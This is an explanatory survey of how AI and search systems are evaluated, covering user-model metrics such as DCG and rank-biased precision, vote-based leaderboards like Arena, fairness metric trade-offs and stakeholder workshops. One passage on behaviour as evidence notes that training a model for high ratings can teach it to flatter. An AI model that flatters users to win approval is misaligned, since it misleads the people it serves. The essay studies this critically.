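Letting readers set the weights suits users with different needs, and personal leaderboards extend this idea. But many readers won't know how many points of accuracy they would give up to save a second, and developers can search for weights that favor their own model. Default weights give readers a starting point and make unusual weights easier to notice.

Reporting the set of undominated systems requires no weights. On the long-input tasks, this set contains five of the 11 models. It excludes GPT-4.1 mini, which is second by arithmetic mean, because GPT-4.1 beats it on every task. It includes Llama 4 Scout, which is eighth by mean, because Scout scores 0.002 more than GPT-4.1 on summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick are also in the set only because of leads of 0.002 or less. If only leads above 0.005 count, the set shrinks to GPT-4.1 and Palmyra X5. The set also tends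 to grow as a benchmark adds tasks, since each new task gives every system another chance to lead. It is most useful for shortening a list when there are few metrics, and a buyer still needs weights to choose among the remaining systems.

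## Metrics built from how people use a system

Evaluators need to justify the weights they give to kinds of error, to tasks or to places in a list of search results. They can look for that justification in how people use the system. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2020 tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Chandar, Diaz and St. Thomas proposed deriving metrics from what users expect of a system and how they respond to its decisions. They accept in the abstract that accuracy and squared error are reusable across many tasks, but object that both make strong assumptions, which often fail when people use a system to reach a goal, as in search, recommendation or games.

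We can set out the approach as five steps:

1. Name the goal that brings people to the system.
2. Observe what they do when they reach it and when they don't.
3. Write a user model, an explicit assumption about how a person uses the output and what they gain from it.
4. Derive the formula for what that user gains.
5. Check whether the resulting scores agree with satisfaction or task success.

The second step depends on what the system records. In a follow-up tutorial, *Mixed Method Development of Evaluation Metrics*, Chandar and Diaz (2021) point out that a product's design can limit what its makers can log, and so which metrics they can compute later.

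### Success and effort in music search

Chandar, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues at the music service Spotify had already followed much of this procedure for a search page that updates at every keystroke (*Developing Evaluation Metrics for Instant Search Using Mixed Methods*, 2019). They began by interviewing 14 users for an hour each. The users searched to listen to something, organise a collection, share music or, rarely, check a fact. They judged a search by whether it succeeded and how much effort it took, and success mattered more.

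The team then looked for the same pattern in 3.4 million logged search sessions. Signs of success, such as playing a track or saving it, separated clearly from signs of effort, such as typing and deleting. The number of clicks fell between the two. A click can mean that someone has found a song or is still looking for it, so more clicks don't necessarily mean more satisfaction.

The usual metric for such a page is the click-through rate. The team replaced it with a success rate, the share of sessions in which the user played, saved or followed something. The two metrics can rank designs differently. For example, a design that gets a click in 70% of sessions and a success in 50% would rank above one with clicks in 60% and successes in 55% by click-through rate, but below it by success rate.

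No such reversal appeared when the team applied both metrics to past online experiments. Both showed an improvement, but success rate showed it more clearly. This is a fairly weak check because the team chose six experiments in which other measures of engagement had already improved. It doesn't establish that success rate would detect a change for the worse, or that users were more satisfied. The metric also misses one of the four goals, checking a fact, because the team found no clear signal of success for it in the interviews. Someone who looks up a singer's name and closes the app therefore counts as a failure.

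### The users behind three search metrics

Search researchers have usually started with an existing formula and then asked what kind of user it would suit. *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility* (Carterette, 2011) divides a model of that user into three parts: how far the person reads, what each document is worth to them, and how those values add up.

Suppose list X has one relevant result, in first place, and list Y has three, in second, third and fourth place. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. It suits a user who reads exactly k results. Reciprocal rank suits a user who stops at the first relevant result.

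Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, adds up the relevance of the results after dividing each by a number that grows slowly with its position i:

DCG = Σ r_i / log₂(i + 1)

Here r_i is the relevance of the result at position i, either 1 or 0 in this example. Carterette shows that DCG equals the expected number of relevant results seen by a user who has a 1/log₂(i + 1) chance of reaching position i. That user always reads the first result and reaches the second 63% of the time, the third 50% and the fourth 43%.

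| Metric | User it suits | List X | List Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | Reads one result | **1** | 0 |
| Precision at 4 | Reads four results | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| Reciprocal rank | Wants one relevant result | **1** | 0.5 |
| DCG | Collects relevant results and may stop anywhere | 1 | **1.56** |

Some of these models imply odd user behaviour. The DCG user has a 29% chance of reaching the tenth result and a 15% chance of reaching the hundredth. Moffat, Thomas and Scholer noted in *Users Versus Models* (2013) that, with no cut-off, this user would read an unlimited number of results on average. The reciprocal rank user never gives up before finding something relevant.

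### Rank-biased precision

In *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Moffat and Zobel (2008) derived their formula from a model of how a user reads search results. The user always reads the first result, and after each result either goes on to the next with probability p, called persistence, or stops.

The user reaches the second result with probability p, the third with probability p², and position i with probability p^(i−1). The expected number of results read is therefore 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). The expected number of relevant results read is the sum of r_i p^(i−1) over all positions. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives rank-biased precision, or RBP:

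RBP = (1 − p) × Σ r_i p^(i−1)

This is the number of relevant results the user finds per result read. List X scores 1 − p, and list Y scores (1 − p)(p + p² + p³). They tie when p + p² + p³ = 1, so the higher-scoring list changes at a persistence (p) of about 0.54. A user with that persistence reads 2.2 results on average.

| Persistence | Results read, on average | RBP of list X | RBP of list Y |
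|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (impatient) | 2 | **0.50** | 0.44 |
| 0.8 (patient) | 5 | 0.20 | **0.39** |
| 0.95 (very patient) | 20 | 0.05 | **0.14** |

The formula shows why neither list is better for everyone. An impatient user is better off with X because they may stop before reaching the results that make Y the richer list.

An evaluator who doesn't know p can average over all its possible values, but must still choose which quantity to average. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Y is better on the average number of relevant results users see (1.08, against 1 for X), but X is better on average RBP (0.50, against 0.30 for Y). Carterette derives the general formulas for both averages. They differ because RBP divides by the number of results read, which gives impatient users more influence. The first average suits users who want to collect as many relevant results as they can, and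 the second suits users who care about how many relevant results they get for each result they read.

### Real searchers

One advantage of persistence is that researchers can estimate it. In *On the distribution of user persistence for rank-biased precision*, Park and Zhang (2007) developed a way to fit it to existing users' behaviour and applied it to a query log from Microsoft's MSN search engine. Carterette reports that studies of click logs found RBP closer to real behaviour than DCG, although researchers and developers used DCG far more. He suspects that DCG measures something else, which developers find more useful.

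Moffat, Thomas and Scholer tested the models more directly by tracking the eyes of 34 people as they searched the web. The tasks ranged from naming the deepest point in the ocean to assessing the risk of identity theft. Averaged over all participants, the chance of continuing after each result was nearly constant, as RBP assumes, at about 0.75.

Individuals differed widely from the average. The estimated chance of continuing after the first result ranged from 0.57 for the least persistent person to 0.99 for the most persistent. The odds of continuing also fell by about two thirds once people had found as many useful documents as they had expected to need. Moffat and colleagues compared a statistical model that included these influences with three simpler ones, in which the chance of continuing was constant, depended only on position, or depended only on the relevance of the current result.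 The fuller model did far better than all three, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

People also often jumped back up the list or skipped a result, and many stopped at the seventh result, the last one visible without scrolling. A user model fitted to one screen layout may therefore be wrong for another. The participants were research students and staff at one university, mostly young and all experienced with search engines, so the exact figures may not apply to other people.

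All of the participants' estimates lie above 0.54, which would make list Y better for every one of them if persistence stayed constant. But someone who wants one answer can stop after the first result on list X. A later metric accounts for this by including the number of useful results that the user wants, T. In Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, the chance of continuing after position i is

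C(i) = ((i + T + T_i − 1) / (i + T + T_i))²

T_i is the number of useful results the user still needs at that point. As the user finds useful results, T_i falls, and so does the chance that they keep looking. X scores higher than Y for a user who wants one result (0.61 to 0.39), but Y scores higher for a user who wants three (0.34 to 0.18).

The choice of list now depends on how many results people want, which an evaluator can ask them instead of choosing p by intuition. This is an improvement, but people may not know the answer. Participants in the eye-tracking study saved more documents for more complex tasks, but their estimates beforehand had not followed that pattern. INST also needs more judgements than RBP to give a precise score, because the users it models sometimes read a long way down. To keep the uncertainty below 0.05 for a user who wants three results, an evaluator may need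 judgements for the first 105 results, compared with 19 for an RBP user who reads equally far on average.

### Whether better scores help searchers

Even a realistic user model simplifies how people behave, so the last of the five steps is to test whether people do better with the system that scores higher. The main early studies used average precision. To compute it, an evaluator takes the precision at the position of each relevant result and divides the sum of these values by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection. The mean over many queries is called mean average precision, or MAP. The user model that corresponds to this metric is strange, because the user's decision to read on depends on relevant results they haven't seen yet.

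Hersh, Turpin and colleagues chose the method of weighting search terms that most improved scores on stored queries, then had people search with it (*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, 2000). *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) recounts that 24 people used two systems with mean average precision (MAP) scores of 0.27 and 0.32, and that the number of relevant documents they saved did not differ significantly.

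That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, although it became a standard reason to doubt offline scores. The experiment measured instance recall, which is the share of the distinct answers to a question that the searcher's documents cover. In the official results from TREC, the series of search evaluations that included the experiment, instance recall was 0.38 with the improved weighting and 0.33 with the baseline. People did somewhat better with the higher-scoring system, but the study was too small to tell whether this was luck.

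Turpin and Scholer's 2006 study is harder to explain away, because the differences between its systems were much larger. They gave 30 people artificial lists of results with MAP scores from 0.55 to 0.95. Lists with higher scores did not help people find one relevant document any faster, and only slightly raised the number they found in five minutes. Scholer (2012) summarised this as no correlation between MAP and performance on simple web search tasks. This may be partly because MAP doesn't fit the first task, since it also depends on how the other relevant documents are ranked, which doesn't help a person who needs only one.

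Al-Maskari and colleagues found the opposite. For each of 56 topics, they chose the search engines with the highest and lowest average precision out of three and hid both behind the same interface. Each of 56 participants had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as possible. With the better engine, participants saved an average of 3.4 documents instead of 2.2, found the first one sooner and made fewer queries. The table divides the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap between the engines. Bold figures mark a significant advantage for the better engine.

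| Average precision, worse and better engine | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.47 | 3.16 and **5.00** | 2.21 and 2.35 |
| 0.04 and 0.19 | 2.18 and **4.08** | 2.20 and **2.70** |
| 0.07 and 0.12 | 1.87 and **2.49** | 1.72 and **2.31** |
| 0.02 and 0.03 | 1.61 and 1.98 | 2.04 and 2.29 |

When the engines' offline scores differed widely, people found much more with the better engine, and this benefit shrank as the scores got closer. The team chose the "better" engine separately for each topic, so it was not always the same one. The study therefore gives good evidence that average precision predicts how well people will do on a topic, but less evidence that an overall ranking of engines predicts which one they should use.

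On the topics where the gap between engines was largest, people saved 58% more documents but were not significantly more satisfied (last column). A researcher who checked a metric only against satisfaction would have missed this benefit.

Later findings are mixed. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, report broadly good correlations between standard offline metrics and people's explicit ratings in laboratory studies. Other studies they review found offline metrics insensitive or invalid, depending on the setting and the outcome used for comparison. In one of their examples, several teams in an early TREC contest concluded from offline tests that links between pages didn't help web search, or made it worse. Links are in fact extremely helpful, but the contest's tasks and definition of relevance didn't represent how people use the web.

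### Generated answers

Many search systems now write an answer instead of returning a list, so positions and persistence no longer describe what the user does. Thomas and colleagues say it isn't clear what an evaluation of such systems should measure. One question they mention is whether a factuality score should reflect only how many of an answer's claims are true or also how complete the answer is.

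In a simple user model, the better of two answers can depend on how many errors the user notices. Suppose a short answer makes five claims, all true, while a long one makes nine true claims and three false ones. The short answer has the higher share of true claims (100% against 75%), but the long one is more complete. Now suppose that each true claim is worth one point to the user, each false claim they believe subtracts four, and they notice a share v of the false claims. The short answer is worth 5 points, and the long one is worth 9 − 12(1 − v), which is higher when v is above 2/3. An expert who would notice more than two thirds of the errors should therefore prefer the long answer, and a beginner who would notice fewer should prefer the short one. The model leaves out the time spent checking, which would favour the short answer.

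Satisfaction is a risky check for generated answers. In the same example, a user who notices none of the false claims may be delighted with the long answer, although it is worth −3 points to them. Thomas and colleagues point out that people can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. To measure task success instead, the evaluator needs to know the right answer, which the user often doesn't.

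### People working with an assistant

When a person works with an AI model, the result depends on how well they work together. Suppose assistant A is right on 90% of questions and assistant B on 85%. If people accept 80% of A's right answers and 95% of B's, and get every other question wrong, they are right 72% of the time with A and 81% of the time with B. A benchmark that tests the models alone would rank A first. B might do better with people because it explains its answers more clearly or asks for missing information.

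Evidence suggests that people often don't get the full benefit of a capable model. *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, a set of lecture slides by Yang, cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. A person can do much better with a model than without it and still fall short of the model alone, so the finding doesn't imply that the models made people worse. But it does mean that an evaluator can't assume a model's score will carry over to the people who use it.

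An assistant's users can also generate more output without producing more of what they were trying to produce. In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

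Of the three measures, activity is the easiest to record, but it isn't a goal in itself. A release is closer to what a company wants, and a download is some evidence that the release was useful to someone else. The figures need some care because 180% is the top of a range and one release can contain more improvements than another. They also describe the effect of AI tools in general and don't compare individual tools. But a company that chose between two coding assistants by how much code its programmers wrote could easily pick the one that led to fewer releases.

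### A leaderboard for each user

A metric that describes one group of users well may not suit another. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) analyse this problem using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They describe three differences between a language model's utility to practitioners (the people who build things with it) and what a leaderboard rewards.

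A practitioner gains from any increase in accuracy, but a model's leaderboard rank improves only if the increase lifts it past a rival. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple methods score 78% and 81% and a large neural network scores 92%. A small, cheap model with 85% accuracy could be what many people need, but it would still come second, so developers who want to top the leaderboard have little reason to build it.

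Leaderboards that rank by accuracy also ignore the cost of running a model, so the top-ranked model can be useless to anyone who can't afford to run it. Practitioners benefit when a model handles unfamiliar inputs or works equally well for different groups of people, but these qualities affect its rank only if the test measures them.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume little about what people want, only that more of a good quality never makes a model less useful, other things being equal. This isn't enough to tell which model a given person should choose, and they conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They propose that leaderboards require developers to report figures such as model size, response time and energy use. Each user could then get a personal ranking by setting their own weights and excluding models that fail a minimum requirement.

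Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest finding the weights by asking people what they would pay, for instance to cut the response time from 200 milliseconds to 100. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and responds in 500 milliseconds, while another is 90% accurate and responds in 100. A developer would pay $1 per 1,000 requests for each point of accuracy and $1 for each 100 milliseconds saved. The first model's extra accuracy is worth $5 and the second's extra speed is worth $4, so the developer should choose the first. The maker of an online game might pay $2 for each 100 milliseconds, which makes the speed worth $8 and the second model the better choice. The two models would tie at $1.25 per 100 milliseconds. This calculation assumes that every 100 milliseconds matters equally, which is unlikely for a game that becomes unplayable above some delay.

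The alternative is to infer people's weights from the models they already use, which economists call revealed preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky see two difficulties: companies seldom publish usage figures, and people may choose a model without complete information. If most people picked a model because it was first on a leaderboard, their choices would reflect the leaderboard's weights more than their own.

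Some leaderboards, such as Artificial Analysis, now publish cost alongside scores, so part of the proposal has come true. Personal weights let a user decide how much accuracy matters compared with speed, but they don't ensure that the accuracy figure reflects anything the user needs. A programmer who gives a coding benchmark all the weight still gets a poor ranking if patches that no maintainer would accept can pass it.

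### Behaviour as evidence of benefit

The most serious objection to the 2020 proposal is that its second step relies on people's behaviour, which is easy to record but isn't always a good guide to what they get from a system. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which tuned its recommendations to attract clicks and found that this did not achieve its real aim of keeping subscribers. Ratings have a similar weakness, since training a model to get high ratings can teach it to flatter.

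Even when a company records the right behaviour, it has to decide how to count it. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, experiment results differed by 20% depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people. An average over interactions gives the most weight to the heaviest users, who may want different things from everyone else.

Better evidence about the quality of search results costs more to collect. Thomas and colleagues think the best judge of a result is someone who knows the subject and had the need that prompted the search. They cite an estimate that judging the results for one TREC contest takes six contractors two to four weeks, typically for only a few tens of queries. Paid strangers and language models can judge far more results for the same money, but they have to guess what the searcher wanted. Judgements also go out of date as the systems change, which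 is a particular problem for generated answers.

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, treat this as a trade-off between realism and the resources an evaluation requires. They borrow a three-level scheme from research on explaining AI decisions. At the most realistic level, people do their real work with the system. At the second, people do a simplified task, such as rating the quality of an output. At the third, which requires the fewest resources, researchers use a formula instead of human participants. Liao and Xiao accept that researchers will often need the less resource-intensive methods, but want them to check how well each one approximates real use and to be open about its limits.

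An inexpensive way to check a metric is to make a system worse on purpose. Thomas and colleagues describe adding factual errors to answers, removing sources, inserting irrelevant documents and introducing delays. A metric meant to reflect users' experience should fall each time, and the size of the fall indicates how sensitive it is. The method works best for changes that everyone agrees are harmful. It can't show whether a user would prefer a short answer to a long one.

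These objections apply at least as strongly to the metrics that the proposal would replace. Accuracy also implies a user, one for whom every error does the same harm, and few researchers test whether such a person exists. RBP's model of the user turned out to be wrong in several respects, but researchers could discover this because the formula came from a definite claim about behaviour. For most evaluators, it is probably most practical to narrow the field using a cheap metric with a plausible user model, then run expensive studies with real users on the few systems that remain. This fails if the metric eliminates the system that would have helped people most, so it is worth including one or two lower-ranked systems in the user study as a check.

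## Whose values a metric should express

A user model describes what one kind of person gains from a system. When people with different aims use the same system, or live with its decisions, an evaluator also has to choose whose gains to count. Diaz and Madaio argue that this choice undermines the common claim that models trained on more data are better. Many developers base that claim on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Diaz and Madaio argue that these experiments show improvement only on particular metrics, which may not reflect how everyone affected by the models would judge their quality.

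### Why metrics are unstable

Diaz and Madaio give several reasons to doubt that one metric can remain a good measure of quality. Metrics can be incompatible because each is an imperfect proxy, and because they may measure different constructs that share a name, such as two ideas of fairness. A metric's meaning can also change over time. Media platforms often treat the time people spend on an item as a sign of its relevance, but faster connections can change that time without changing the item's relevance. Developers also use different metrics at different stages, from inexpensive tests on stored data to trials with real users. One system may also serve subtasks that need different metrics, as when a search engine serves both people looking for a particular website and people reviewing the literature.

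Metrics also change how people behave. When schools judged teachers by test scores, some teachers taught to the test, and in the worst cases staff altered the scores. Social scientists call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) opens by quoting his line that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The size of the effect depends on local culture. Diaz and Madaio cite a study of two newsrooms, one French and one American, that had similar web traffic data but let it influence their journalism in very different ways.

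### Does conflict grow with scale?

These problems could affect any metric. Diaz and Madaio's claim about scale is more specific, and has four steps:

1. Evaluation data reflect the people they come from, and the sampling method determines who those people are.
2. The number of subgroups in the data grows with the amount of data.
3. Subgroups can have incompatible values, and so need incompatible metrics.
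4. The risk that a single metric misjudges a model for some group therefore grows with the amount of data.

Good evidence supports the first step. Diaz and Madaio cite surveys showing that fewer than 20% of Americans used Twitter, and that social media users were richer and better educated than other people.

The second step is nearly a mathematical truth. A group that makes up 0.1% of a population has a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100 people, a 63% chance in a sample of 1,000, and is almost certain to appear in a sample of 10,000. But the group is still only about 0.1% of the largest sample, so its values hardly affect the average. The larger sample mainly reveals a conflict that the smaller one missed. New conflicts arise when a product reaches new kinds of people. This often happens as AI companies grow, but it isn't the same as having more data.

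For the third step, Diaz and Madaio have plenty of evidence that values differ. In one experiment, people in 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and their choices varied between cultures. Researchers in India found that unfairness there often follows caste and religion, which Western fairness measures tend to leave out. Neither finding shows that these groups would rank the same AI systems differently.

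The fourth step is mostly conjecture. Diaz and Madaio cite studies in which larger models produced more toxic text or gave less truthful answers, and one in which models trained on a larger set of images more often labelled Black people's faces as criminal. These studies are good evidence that one metric can improve while another gets worse. However, researchers chose the metrics in all of them, and two of the three varied the size of the model, not the range of people. A direct test would let several communities choose their own metrics and then check whether each metric improves with scale. Diaz and Madaio suggest such research and leave the outcome open. Later studies of how different groups vote on models, discussed below, provide evidence about the third step but not the fourth.

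### Fairness metrics that cannot all be equal

One conflict between metrics has been proved mathematically. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that equal reliability made the disparity ProPublica found almost unavoidable.

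The proof needs only the confusion matrix. Suppose a group has N members and a share p of them, the base rate, will reoffend. If the tool misses a share FNR of these people (the false-negative rate), it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. If its precision is P, there are (1 − P)/P false alarms for each correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

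FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate, their false-positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of each group that reoffends. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and equal false-negative rates, the false-positive rate would therefore have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

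The table applies these base rates to three imaginary tools. Each cell lists the figure for Black defendants first, then the figure for white defendants.

| | Precision | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 60% and 60% | 49% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Tool Y | 60% and 60% | 30% and 30% | 57% and 30% |
| Tool Z | 71% and 60% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |

Each tool treats the groups equally on two metrics and unequally on the third. An evaluator who ranks the tools by the gap in precision would place X above Z, but one who ranks them by the gap in false-positive rates would do the reverse.

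The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also make an exception for perfect prediction, but the tool only has to avoid false alarms. If it does, its precision is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses half of the reoffenders in each. Few real tools come close to this, so more data or a better model usually won't remove the conflict.

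Different metrics matter most to different people. Equal precision matters to a judge, who needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. Equal false-positive rates matter to defendants who would not reoffend and could lose their freedom because of a false alarm. Equal false-negative rates may matter more in medical screening, where a missed case denies someone further testing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing metrics this way, according to how the system will be used.

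Equality on a metric also doesn't guarantee that anyone is better off. The same book gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold, the group with the lower base rate has a lower false-positive rate. Lowering that group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, which matches the other group's. The gap closes because more innocent people in one group are flagged, and nobody in the other group benefits. This is one reason to be cautious about equal false-positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects them as a measure of fairness.

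The proof gives Diaz and Madaio a clear example of metrics that technical improvements are unlikely to reconcile. The conflict comes from the base rates and what each person stands to lose. The proof doesn't show that Black and white defendants hold different values.

### Rankings based on votes

An evaluator can ask people which answers they prefer instead of choosing a formula. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena reported in 2026 that it had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

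Leaderboards like this usually convert votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score. If A's score is a and B's is b, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Under this formula, the odds of winning multiply, so if A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time (odds of 2.25). The scores also account for the strength of each model's opponents, which a plain win rate ignores.

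*DSArena* (2026), a November leaderboard for data-analysis agents, used 2,038 votes to rank Claude Opus 5 first and GPT-5.6 Sol second. Opus won 88.5% of its comparisons, a large lead over Sol's 78.6%.

A single score per model can't represent every pattern of preference, though. Suppose model A beats each of models B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B wins the most votes overall, although most voters prefer A to B and A to C. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to replace Bradley-Terry, and adds that entering a duplicate of one model can also change the ranking.

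### Controlling for style

Voters may reward an answer for its length or layout as well as its content. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, a lead of 0.20 in log-odds. If the analysis attributes 0.24 to A's longer answers, A's adjusted score is 0.04 lower than B's. The formula then predicts that A would win 49% of votes if their answers were equally long.

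When the Arena team applied this adjustment in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for length was more than five times as large as any other. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

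A longer answer may win because it explains more, so removing the effect of length can also remove some of the quality. The adjusted ranking is therefore not purely a ranking by substance. Both Arena teams acknowledge this limit, which arises because they analysed existing votes and did not run an experiment that varied length alone. Someone who finds well-formatted answers easier to use also has a good reason to prefer the unadjusted ranking.

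The Llama result illustrates Goodhart's law. Arena said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how developers can also reach a high rank by testing several versions privately and publishing only the scores they choose. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes the best result, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, even if none of the versions is designed to please voters.

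### How rankings differ between voters

People who choose to vote on a website may not resemble the wider public. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, the research company where they work. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and then compared them. The team adjusted the results for 28 models to match census data.

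A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance probably explains some of these shifts, because many of the lower-ranked models had very similar scores. But chance alone wouldn't explain why age had about twice the effect of politics or ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups.

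The overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much more certain. It had a 95.6% probability of being the best model and ranked first among older people in both countries. A company serving the general public could therefore choose it with some confidence, though one serving young Americans had reason to consider Magistral. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM at the time, so its rank depended more on whether models were judged by votes or benchmarks than on who voted.

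Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would have opposite majorities. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because votes on English prompts favored a different model from votes on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular on non-English prompts.

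These are the most extreme pairs, so they don't show how often groups disagree. They also don't establish that people who write in Polish have different values. Everyone may want fluent and correct answers, and some models may write better Polish than others. Diaz and Madaio distinguish between a model that performs worse for one group on a shared metric and groups that need different metrics. The Arena data could reflect either. The differences by age are better evidence for the third step of their argument, because the groups used the same language and ranked the same models, though they may have asked about different things.

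### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

| Leaderboard | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
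|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers based on web searches) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry score. A loss to an opponent that a model should beat 95% of the time lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal. Without those two votes, this version overtook another version of GPT-4.

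The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the votes that mattered most to the ranking. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were also closely related and had nearly equal scores, so a user would have lost little by choosing either. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team under the same method. The test does show that a model can rank first on tens of thousands of votes and still be practically tied with the second. MT-bench's ranking was harder to change, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, though it also compared only six models.

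### Asking people to revise a definition

Voters can choose between two answers, but they can't change what the leaderboard measures. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) involved people before anyone had built a metric. They held six workshops with 23 adults in New York about "erasure", a harm that Corvi and colleagues had already defined as speech that disempowers social groups by treating them as more alike than they are. Examples include denying that a group exists and dismissing its suffering.

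Participants described their experiences and wrote their own definitions before seeing the researchers' version. They then sorted example sentences, discussed the existing definition and worked through scenarios involving AI systems. Their views largely matched the definition. One participant, for instance, recalled saying they were Taiwanese and being told they were Chinese.

They also questioned the definition's limits. Many thought that insulting a dominant group could be harmful without being erasure. They judged a women-only event to be exclusion but not erasure, unless the organisers also implied that trans women were not women. They also found that the definition did not fully cover the failure to credit a group for its cultural contributions, a form of erasure that Nguyen and colleagues propose adding.

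Several participants saw erasure in repeated patterns, such as an AI model that writes about a heterosexual couple every time someone asks for a love story. Suppose system A writes 100 stories about many kinds of couple and makes one dismissive remark. System B also writes 100 stories and makes no such remarks, but all its couples are heterosexual. A metric that checks each story separately would rank B higher, but one that also checks the whole set for missing groups could rank A higher.

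The workshops are better evidence that this method can reveal gaps than that the revised definition is right. The participants were mostly young and politically liberal, and the researchers recruited adults in general, not groups especially exposed to erasure. People shown the existing definition also tended to say it looked reasonable. The researchers did not build a metric from the suggested changes or test whether the changes would improve one.

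### Approval is not benefit

Votes and ratings record what people like, which may not be what helps them. Petrova and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that human raters give too little weight to factual errors and favour assertive answers. In Petrova and colleagues' own study, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. People can thus have a clear favourite without being able to say which model is safer, perhaps because ordinary conversations give them little chance to find out.

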